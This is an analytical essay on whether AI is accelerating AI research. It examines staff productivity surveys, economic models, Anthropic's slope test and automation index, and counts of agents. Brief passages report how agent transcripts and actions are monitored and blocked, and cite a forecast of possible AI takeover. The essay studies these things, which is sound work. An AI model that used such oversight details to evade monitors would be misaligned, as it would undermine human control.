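Employees can also have a reason to give low estimates. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.5, it treated the survey as evidence that the model fell short of a capability threshold, provided that the median estimate was below 3 times and fewer than half of respondents believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher. An employee who wanted a smooth release therefore had a small reason to answer low. The March median of about 4 would have failed the first condition, but by then the company had rewritten its safety policy, and it based its decision mainly on how Mythos Preview performed in daily work.

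### Why staff are still worth asking

Employees use the models before anyone else. Anthropic's staff had been working with Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Employees also know which parts of building a model take the most time, and they can see work that the company will never publish.

Standard tests have become less useful for finding a model's limits. Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's automated research tasks that the company no longer treats them as evidence of what the model can't do. Staff could still describe its limits in a separate survey of 18 people, reporting that it struggled to manage itself on ambiguous week-long tasks and had weaknesses in research taste and in checking its own work. A company promoting its model has little reason to invent such complaints.

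Only one of the 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improving the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would drop if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

Repeated surveys can also reveal a trend even if every answer is too high. If staff always overstate their output by half, a true rise from 2 times to 3 times will appear as a rise from 3 to 4.5, which is the same 50% increase. This works only if the bias stays constant, and there are reasons to think it won't. If AI becomes twice as fast at the coding tasks of the researcher in the example above, her speed-up on the old week's work rises only from 1.8 to 1.9, because the other half of that week takes as long as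 before. Her speed-up on the work she does now rises from 5.5 to 10.5. A series of surveys in which people gave the second kind of answer would show a large acceleration even though the original job was getting done only slightly faster.

A single METR survey provides a rough trend. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The first number relies on memory and the last is a forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare the forecast with their later estimates. Anthropic's published series is harder to use because the company changed both the sample and the wording between its first survey and the March poll.

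### What a usable survey would ask

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed. Its question about how many months it would have taken to produce the same value without AI is a reasonable starting point, because it counts extra work only for what it is worth. Respondents differ in which wording they find natural, so it helps to ask in two or three ways, which can also reveal inconsistent answers. The question also needs to state its baseline. "Without any AI" and "with last year's model" are both sensible, but a series of surveys has to use the same one throughout.

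METR also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more value the company's employees produce with AI. These people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off, and they may be less biased than someone judging their own work. But they also work for the company, so loyalty could still bias their estimates.

The sample should be large enough that one enthusiast can't change the result much, and it should include people who rarely use AI. The result would be much easier to interpret if companies published the exact question, the number of people they invited and the full spread of answers. Short conversations with a few respondents would also help, since Anthropic's earlier numbers fell after it clarified the question.

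Another approach is to ask people what they would give up to keep the tools. METR's median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries and partly because employers get most of the benefit of faster work. It proposes a stricter version in which some participants actually lose access for a month and researchers also ask employers how much money would make up for the loss.

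## From faster work to faster AI progress

Suppose an engineer is right that AI has made her coding eight times faster. The resulting speed-up in staff work overall depends on how much of that work is coding. The speed-up in AI progress then depends on how much research needs besides staff, mainly chips. The speed-up usually gets smaller at each step.

### From faster coding to faster staff

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only one part of a job gets faster. If that part used to take a share p of the time and now goes s times faster, the whole job goes S times faster, where

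S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's working time and becomes 8 times faster, it shrinks to 5% of the old total. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the same work now takes 65% of the old time, and she works 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so her speed-up can never exceed 1 / 0.6 = 1.67.

These inputs are illustrative, but they show that coding's share of the work can matter more than its speed. Doubling the coding speed again, to 16 times, raises the overall speedup only to 1.6 times. Raising coding's share from 40% to 60%, with coding speed still at 8 times, raises it to 2.1 times.

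The law assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work, and it can overstate or understate her speed-up if that mix changes. If checking the AI's code takes up another 10% of her old working time, her speed-up falls to 1.33. But if coding takes less time, she will probably do more of it, and some of the extra code will be useful. With a fixed mix of work, she would finish 1.54 times as many of the same projects, so her code output would grow only 1.54 times. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, so either they have changed what they work on or their code has become far wordier.

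In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa starts from that eightfold figure and lets the mix of work change. He uses a production function, an economist's formula for how inputs combine into output. In the simplest version, Cobb-Douglas, multiplying code output by M multiplies a researcher's total output by M^β, where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the staff speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

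At β = 0.4, the same formula gives 2.3, compared with 1.54 from Amdahl's law. The results differ because code beyond what the old mix of projects needed adds no output under Amdahl's law, while under Cobb-Douglas every doubling of code raises total output by the same percentage.

Kwa then checks how much his answer depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it's a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time out of coding. For code output to have grown eightfold, coding must then have become about 23 times faster per hour, and the time this frees for other work gives a speed-up of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers will shift their time into coding, so coding only needs to be about 5 times faster per hour, and the speed-up is 2.91. The speed-up barely changes because the two effects nearly cancel. That is partly luck, since they cancel best when code output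 has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to eightfold.

The narrow range does not account for variation in β, an input that matters more. Kwa sets β at 50% because that is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. At 30%, an eightfold increase in code gives a speed-up of only 1.87.

He also considers the possibility that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than routine code, which lowers the range to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5. There are three plausible ways for the true figure to be below 2:

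- Wordiness. Correcting for it with the factor of 1.83 from METR's early-2025 trial lowers the range to between 1.84 and 2.08.
- Low-value code. Staff may be producing large amounts of code that does little for research.
- Poor use of time. Kwa's model assumes that researchers split their time in whatever way most helps research, but they may write extra code because it has become fun.

Kwa thinks only very large effects of this kind would bring the speed-up below 2. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, commented on a draft that moderate ones would be enough. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which gives a speed-up of about 1.6 by Kwa's simplest formula. Rush also objected to concluding so much from a single metric. Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code could also make his estimate too low. If AI makes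 the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the estimated speed-up rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Rush's corrections seem at least as plausible as the uncorrected count, so the eightfold figure is decent evidence for a staff speed-up above 1.5x and weak evidence for one above 2x.

### From faster staff to faster research

Experiments need computing power, or compute, as well as people. A common model makes the rate of research progress proportional to

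L^a × C^(1 − a)

where L is the amount of labour, C is the amount of compute and a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. If labour becomes four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress goes 4^0.5 = 2 times as fast when a is 0.5, and 4^0.3 = 1.5 times as fast when a is 0.3. These values of a are also illustrative.

Spending offers a rough way to estimate the exponent a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's exponent equals its share of the budget. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, a fourfold staff speed-up yields 1.6 times the progress.

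This model is most reliable for small changes. It puts no limit on how much extra labour can speed up research. At a = 0.5, a thousand times as much labour would make research 32 times faster on the same chips, which is hard to believe if most ideas need a large test run. When labour and compute are poor substitutes, the speedup from adding labour is limited. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's findings as inconclusive.

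The model can also underestimate AI progress, because researchers with more time to think may design experiments that need less compute, and so learn more from the same chips.

It also leaves out data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate many mathematics problems and keep those with verified answers, which gives future models good training material. This works for coding and mathematics because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In fields where answers are hard to check, faster researchers may have to wait for data as well as chips.

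### Do Anthropic's two statements fit together?

Anthropic reported that its research staff were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. But it also said that AI made its overall progress less than twice as fast, and Kwa quotes the company as describing AI's contribution as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace.

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated how much faster AI would progress if staff did all their work, not just coding, four times as fast. He sets the labour exponent at 0.55, so research goes 4^0.55 = 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to using more compute to train each model, which faster staff don't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the normal rate of progress would require staff to work about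 5.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to several staff speed-ups.

| Staff speed-up | Progress at a = 0.3 | Progress at a = 0.55 | Progress at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's own guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
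| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

So the two statements are compatible unless the exponent is near the top of Greenblatt's range. "Well short" is harder to reconcile with them, because 1.75 isn't far from 2, but it fits easily if the exponent is low or if the survey overstated the speed-up, as Anthropic suspects.

The company also makes a more demanding claim, that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Ten times a fourfold uplift is about 40. For an uplift of that size to produce only a doubling, the exponent in Greenblatt's formula must be about 0.25, because 39^0.25 = 2.5, and two-thirds of 2.5 plus one-third is 2. That exponent is a little below both his range and the salary share of one third. By Greenblatt's reading, a doubling takes a speed-up of around 8 in the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

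Since Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, outsiders can't tell whether it used a low exponent or meant something else by uplift. Greenblatt suggests that the company may only have meant that its survey result would be 40 by the time progress doubled, in which case the figure would be weak evidence of how fast anyone was working.

The exponent affects how close Anthropic is to its own warning threshold. If Greenblatt's numbers are right and the survey is accurate, raising the staff speed-up from 4 to 5.3 would double progress. If it takes a speed-up of 40, the doubling could be many models away.

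Greenblatt doesn't believe the fourfold figure. If he did, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would shorten from 4 years away to 1.3 years away. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

Some people replied that individual speed-ups can't simply be averaged. A project moves at the pace of its slowest stage, so most employees could work four times faster while the company hardly sped up. Others answered that the company would then move people and money to the slow stage. Both effects are probably real, and which is stronger depends on how quickly the company can reorganise. If reorganising takes longer than the two or three months between new models, the slow stages will matter more than the formulas suggest.

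### The pace of the models themselves

Another approach is to check whether finished models have been improving faster. Anthropic uses a standard from its safety policy. It considers AI research automated if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace so that two years of progress happen in one.

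Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so buying more chips or hiring more people doesn't bring a company closer to the line. The rule makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop, not ordinary growth. But Kwa points out that the effects of AI acceleration and ordinary growth combine. If a company had eight times as much compute in two years and its researchers were 3.5 times faster, its research effort would be about 5.1 times as large, while AI's own contribution would only just have reached a factor of 2. Some of that effort would go into solving harder problems, but progress could still become very fast before the company crossed its line.

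In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test of whether its models were improving faster than before. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, into one score per model, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then plotted its best models' scores over time and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

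A range that wide suggests that Mythos Preview alone strongly affects the result. Suppose scores normally rise by 1 point a month, and the newest model lands 4 points above that line. Scores have risen by 12 points over the last eight months, or 1.5 a month, and by 6 points over the last two months, or 3 a month. Moving the breakpoint from eight months ago to two months ago therefore doubles the ratio of the new rate to the old one.

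Anthropic adds that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely, that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change that score, and that the trend may not continue. Even so, the lowest ratio is close to 2. Whether Anthropic had met its standard therefore depended on what caused the bend, and the company gave four reasons for not attributing it to AI.

Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the part it can least substantiate in public, because the details are research secrets, though it gave external reviewers more information. Interviews about specific advances could still miss AI help spread across thousands of small tasks, none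 of which anyone would remember as a breakthrough.

Anthropic also argues that the bend can't reflect Mythos Preview's own contribution to research, because staff built the model with the help of earlier ones. Greenblatt replies that this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more.

The remaining reasons are that converting staff speed-up to AI progress gave a multiplier below 2, and that the supposedly major AI discoveries proved less significant than claimed when Anthropic looked into them. The conversion deserves less weight than the interviews because it depends on the unpublished calculation.

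Todd offers another explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. Mythos Preview may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. It is also only one data point.

Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It considers the slope test most useful for ruling out acceleration, reasoning that if scores aren't rising faster than before, AI can't be accelerating them. That holds only if progress would have continued at its old pace without AI. A steady trend does rule out a visible acceleration, but if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep scores rising at the same rate.

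### Is the loop closing?

METR has since examined the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that "a majority (perhaps ≈80%)" of Anthropic's current acceleration is due to AI. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in late 2025, which counts against Todd's explanation. METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic found in April, because people could have made the advances behind Mythos Preview while later models did more of the work. Noahpinion cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's own index and on data that outsiders can't check.

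Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025. If that is right, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the doubling in the company's safety threshold. This calculation is rough because it combines two second-hand reports that may use different baselines. Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, but this confuses the definition with the safety threshold. The definition requires a system that develops its successor with full autonomy.

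AI could also double the pace of research once without speeding it up further. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that better AI would keep raising the growth rate even if the company added no staff or chips.

Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1. The first, the return to research, is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from better algorithms, about 6.5 points each time they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.7. The third, how much research effort rises with each extra point, is almost unknown, but it must be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

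The researchers check whether AI is near that level by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave staff no speed-up at the start and the full fourfold speed-up by the end. On that assumption, the speed-up grew by 9% with each point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Growth of 15% a point would have required a speed-up of more than nine times. They conclude that the loop doesn't sustain itself yet, though it appears to be getting stronger.

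The 9% is generous because it uses a survey figure that they consider very likely too high and treats staff output as all of research effort. With a = 0.5, a fourfold staff speed-up only doubles research effort, which gives about 4% per point. If the staff speed-up is 1.55, as Greenblatt guesses, the result is less than 3% even without this adjustment for a.

Other changes would reverse the conclusion. The researchers assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and nothing else changed, the bar drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent jump. If output had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent return would be 19% a point.

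Their equations also provide a check that doesn't use surveys. If a company spends efficiently, the response of research effort to better AI equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor for the extent to which better models can replace a larger number of AI workers. Older estimates put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for the loop to sustain itself, and at 0.15, all of it. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be 5% or 50%.

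Even a self-sustaining loop could speed up progress only briefly. If training needs two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost and progress stalls, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes are also close to their limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. But in a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they don't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

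The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That shortfall is much larger than the gap between 9% and 15%, but it's close to what Cunningham and colleagues' method gives with Greenblatt's 1.55, which leaves the loop more than five times too weak. Naam also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI adds less speed than the last, and that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

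Others expect AI to fully automate AI research soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that he expects the trend to speed up, if anything, and he gives a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at basic sums to solving major open problems within a few years. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

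Thezvi agrees with the direction of these updates but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. METR's report should change little for readers who already believed the companies. But although its 80% is still a guess, the report is much stronger evidence than another company statement for readers who discounted the companies' claims because of their stake in the answer.

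Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different companies. METR's evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, while Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. Naam barely uses Anthropic data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed. Anthropic may be accelerating faster than OpenAI, or its internal index may rise faster than its models' usefulness in everyday research. Anthropic figures on the length of real tasks its models can complete would help distinguish between these two explanations.

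## Scores for how automated AI research is

An automation score is based on a list of the tasks that go into a new model, with a rating of how much of each task AI does. It is meant to avoid the limits of two other measures. The share of code written by AI covers only one part of AI research, and staff surveys rely on guesses about working without AI.

### Epoch AI's task list

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For the United States they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are too broad to track the automation of AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is analyzing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

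Epoch AI's list of June 2026 is a more detailed version for frontier AI companies only. Its three authors compiled it from earlier research and brainstorming. It has six phases, each divided into subcategories and then into tasks. The run phase, for instance, covers monitoring training runs, keeping the chips working, and keeping the service that answers users stable. The authors split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also made finer distinctions where taste matters, such as in deciding whether to scale up a promising training method, because people disagree about how well AI can make such judgments.

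They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. The table applies their scale to one job. The examples in the last column are illustrative and not from Epoch AI.

| Level | What AI does | Looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts herself |
| 1 | Helps occasionally | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
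| 2 | Assists with parts of the task | AI summarises the logs, and she finds and fixes the fault |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | She points to the likely fault, AI writes the fix, and she decides what to do next |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request | She asks AI to keep the run healthy, corrects it occasionally and approves its repairs |
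| 5 | Works alone | AI looks after the run with little or no human involvement |

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in who works out the steps. Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether a task is Level 3 or Level 4, and Anthropic's headline figure depends on that choice.

The authors call their ratings quite subjective and say the list may have missed tasks. They published it in Epoch AI's newsletter for informal takes, as their own view and not the organisation's. For forecasting, their more important reservation is that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. AI systems that can pass results directly to each other may never need to write the summary memos that people write. They might also make progress by routes unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. So the average rating could rise a lot because of tasks that weren't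 holding research back, or stay low because of tasks that no longer matter.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic built what it calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index by applying Epoch AI's scale to its own list of tasks. The company presented the index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

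*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then examined how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

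In the August 2026 index, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. If the 378 finest categories all counted equally, Claude would have gone from leading at most 3 to leading about 98.

The 90% includes the 26% that Claude leads, so Claude collaborates on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it. Ghaffary obscures this overlap by reporting that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes Claude as "directing" more than a quarter of the company's research and development, which sounds as if Claude sets the agenda. But at level 4 a person still makes the request, supervises and approves the result. Level 5, as Mint explains, is the first level at which AI would identify the problem itself and then develop, test and deploy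 a solution without people.

### Why the share jumped

The share of tasks above a cut-off can jump even when the underlying change is steady, so going from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't necessarily mean growth was explosive. Suppose every task has an exact degree of automation, and these degrees follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If 1% of tasks were past the cut-off for level 4 in February, the cut-off was 2.33 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the tasks are) above the average task. In August, with 26% past it, the cut-off was 0.64 standard deviations above the average. So the average rose by about 1.7 standard deviations.

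The same improvement in the preceding half-year would have taken the share from about 0.003% to 1%, and few people would have noticed. Another improvement of that size would take it from 26% to about 85%. Three equal improvements would therefore have multiplied the share by more than 300, then by 26, then by a little over three.

The level 3 figure makes it possible to convert this rise into levels. In August, 90% of the work was above the cut-off for level 3 and 26% was above the cut-off for level 4, so the two cut-offs were about 1.9 standard deviations apart. A rise of 1.7 standard deviations is therefore a little less than one level. If the February figure was really 0.1%, which also counts as "under 1%", the rise would be about 1.3 levels. A rise of about one level for the average task in six months is fast on a five-step scale, but it sounds much less dramatic than "26-fold".

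The absence of any work at level 5 is weaker evidence about the future than it seems. If the cut-off for level 5 were another 1.9 standard deviations up, only about 0.5% of the work would have been above it in August, and one more rise like the last would bring that share to about 19%. The step to level 5 is probably larger than that, though, because it requires a company to trust AI without checking its work. A company could also choose to keep people involved.

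All this assumes a bell curve. If many similar tasks were just below level 4 in February, one better model could have raised them all to level 4, and the average would have moved by less than 1.7 standard deviations.

### What could be wrong with the score

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic had its own model do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. On the bell curve above, a rater that was too generous by half a standard deviation, or about a quarter of a level, would turn a true share of 13% into 26%. If the rater was equally generous for both months, the estimated rise in the average would still be 1.7 standard deviations, so the trend would deserve more trust than the 26%. Having the people who do the tasks rate a random sample, without seeing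 Claude's ratings, would show how large the bias is.

Written records may also misrepresent the work. An agent can leave a full log of a small task, while an hour of thought about which experiment to run may leave one line on Slack, or nothing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, so more human work may be going unrecorded. Still, the Slack messages and internal documents Anthropic used do capture work that people did without AI, which logs of AI use would miss, and they depend less on memory than a survey does. Data on how researchers spend their time, one of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, would help measure the work these records miss.

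The total also depends on how much each task counts. Take a team that did 100 tasks in February, of which 20 were making charts, and suppose the charts took up 5% of its working hours. By July AI leads the making of charts and nothing else. Charts are now so cheap that the team asks for 120 of them, alongside the same 80 other tasks. The share of work that AI leads is then:

- 5%, weighting tasks by the hours they took in February
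- 20%, counting February's tasks
- 60%, counting July's tasks

IT之家's account of the method doesn't mention weights. Giving every category the same weight would stop large numbers of easy tasks from inflating the score, since all the charts a team made would count as one category. But a trivial category would then count as much as a crucial one. The ideal weight would be a task's importance to progress, though that is the hardest weight to measure.

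Equal weights wouldn't fully solve the problem of tasks that AI makes easy, since some categories may exist only because AI made them practical. Anthropic drew its tasks from July, so the February figure presumably comes from rating July's tasks by how automated they were in February. New AI-led categories would then raise the August score more than the February one, which exaggerates the increase. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because the result depends on whether they price last year's shopping basket or this year's. They often calculate both, and Anthropic could do the same by also rating a list of tasks from its February records.

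These objections are mostly reasons to think 26% is too high, but none makes it plausible that nothing changed. The rise is good evidence that Anthropic's staff hand over whole tasks much more often than they did in February. It fits other company data, such as a fivefold increase in engineers' commits over half a year, which Inc. Russia reports.

### From the score to speed

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the staff speed-up that these shares imply, if they are shares of working time before AI. If AI makes level 4 tasks ten times faster and level 3 tasks twice as fast, and doesn't help with the remaining 10%, the same work takes 2.6% + 32% + 10% = 44.6% of the time it took before, a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

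Most of that speed-up comes from level 3. The speed-up would rise only to 2.4 if level 4 tasks took no time, but would fall to 1.6 if level 3 tasks went 1.3 times as fast instead of twice as fast. So the level 4 share, which made the headlines, affects current speed less than the two-thirds of the work at level 3, where people still direct AI closely. The index doesn't measure how much time AI saves on that work.

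### The 30,000 agents and other figures

Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that this counts only agents on the company's most-used internal platform, so the total could be higher. A count this large means that agents are part of everyday work at Anthropic and that no team of people could watch them all. Anthropic's other figures don't support treating the agents as 30,000 extra researchers.

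One of the two counts comes from a study of Anthropic's workforce, published in October. Citing the study, Inc. Russia reports that agents worked six hours for every hour worked by people in August, and that the company has more than 3,500 employees. In a 40-hour week, 3,500 people work 140,000 hours, and six times that is 840,000 agent hours. It would take only 5,000 agents running around the clock to produce that many. The two counts must define an agent or its working time differently.

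Time that agents spend waiting for a person to respond could explain the gap. Inc. Russia writes that this waiting takes up 80% of the time in Claude sessions. If so, about 6,000 of the 30,000 would be active at any moment, close to the 5,000. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the figure as 80% of session *delays*, which could mean much less waiting, so the match may be a coincidence.

The monitoring data suggest that many agents do short tasks. An automated system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which Business Today puts at one or two in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If 30,000 agents ran continuously, the average transcript would cover only three to six minutes.

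Human reviewers see about 50 of the flagged cases a week. Another monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and is separate from the supervision in the definition of level 4, which is meant to ensure the task is done correctly.

OpenAI's usage figures need the same caution. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce). The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. That increase doesn't mean OpenAI's legal staff got 13 times as much done, and the figure for researchers is no better as a measure of research.

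Anthropic's last measurement is the share of its computing power for AI research and development that went to safety work. In one week of July, that share was about 6%, and for the AI-driven part of the work it was about 12%. If the total includes the AI-driven part, that part can't have used much more than half of the computing power, because its safety work alone would then have exceeded 6% of the total. Anthropic considers both shares conservative because they leave out work that improves safety and capabilities together.

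### Later evidence and other companies

Anthropic plans to update the index regularly, with outside evaluators monitoring the updates, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The next edition could be hard to interpret. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI developers agree to slow down, and because the index measures how staff use AI, a new rule requiring human approval could lower the score even as the models improved.

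The closest thing to outside validation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. It didn't check the index. According to Globaia's summary, it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers describe "signs of life". This is consistent with the absence of work at level 5 but doesn't help distinguish level 3 from level 4. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

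An alternative to rating from records is to test AI on the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results by the standards they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be useless until somebody fixes it, so the score doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the jobs. Epoch AI also doesn't build frontier models, so the results may not apply to companies that do. But the method shows what AI can do without help, whereas Anthropic's index can't separate that from what staff choose to hand over.

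Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measurements. None appears to have published the same index, although OpenAI has used Epoch AI's categories to sort its agents' output. Business Today notes that there is no standard method. If a rival reported 40%, using tasks from its own records and ratings from its own model, nobody could tell whether its research was more automated than Anthropic's, because ratings a quarter of a level more generous could account for the gap. A fair comparison would need a shared task list and the same raters for both companies.

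## Products and demonstrations built by AI

Outsiders can download a program that AI wrote and check whether it works, whereas they can't recompute Anthropic's automation score. Bun, for example, is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reported that Claude Code had been running since June on a version of Bun that AI had translated into Rust. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched the Claude Code files on his computer and found the version number of a Bun release that had not yet come out, which supports the claim.

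A working product doesn't show how often AI fails at similar jobs, because companies choose which projects to write about. Suppose a company gives AI 20 projects and publicises any that succeed. If AI succeeds at only 10% of such projects, the company has an 88% chance of at least one success to announce. If AI succeeds at 80%, an announcement is almost certain, but that makes it only about 1.1 times as likely as at the 10% rate. If the company had named a single project in advance, success would have been 8 times as likely at the 80% rate as at the 10% rate.

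A reader also can't tell from the product how much people contributed. To judge that, the reader needs to know how many people worked on it and for how long, what it cost, what the AI started with, which attempts failed, and what had to be fixed afterwards.

### Sora for Android and Cowork

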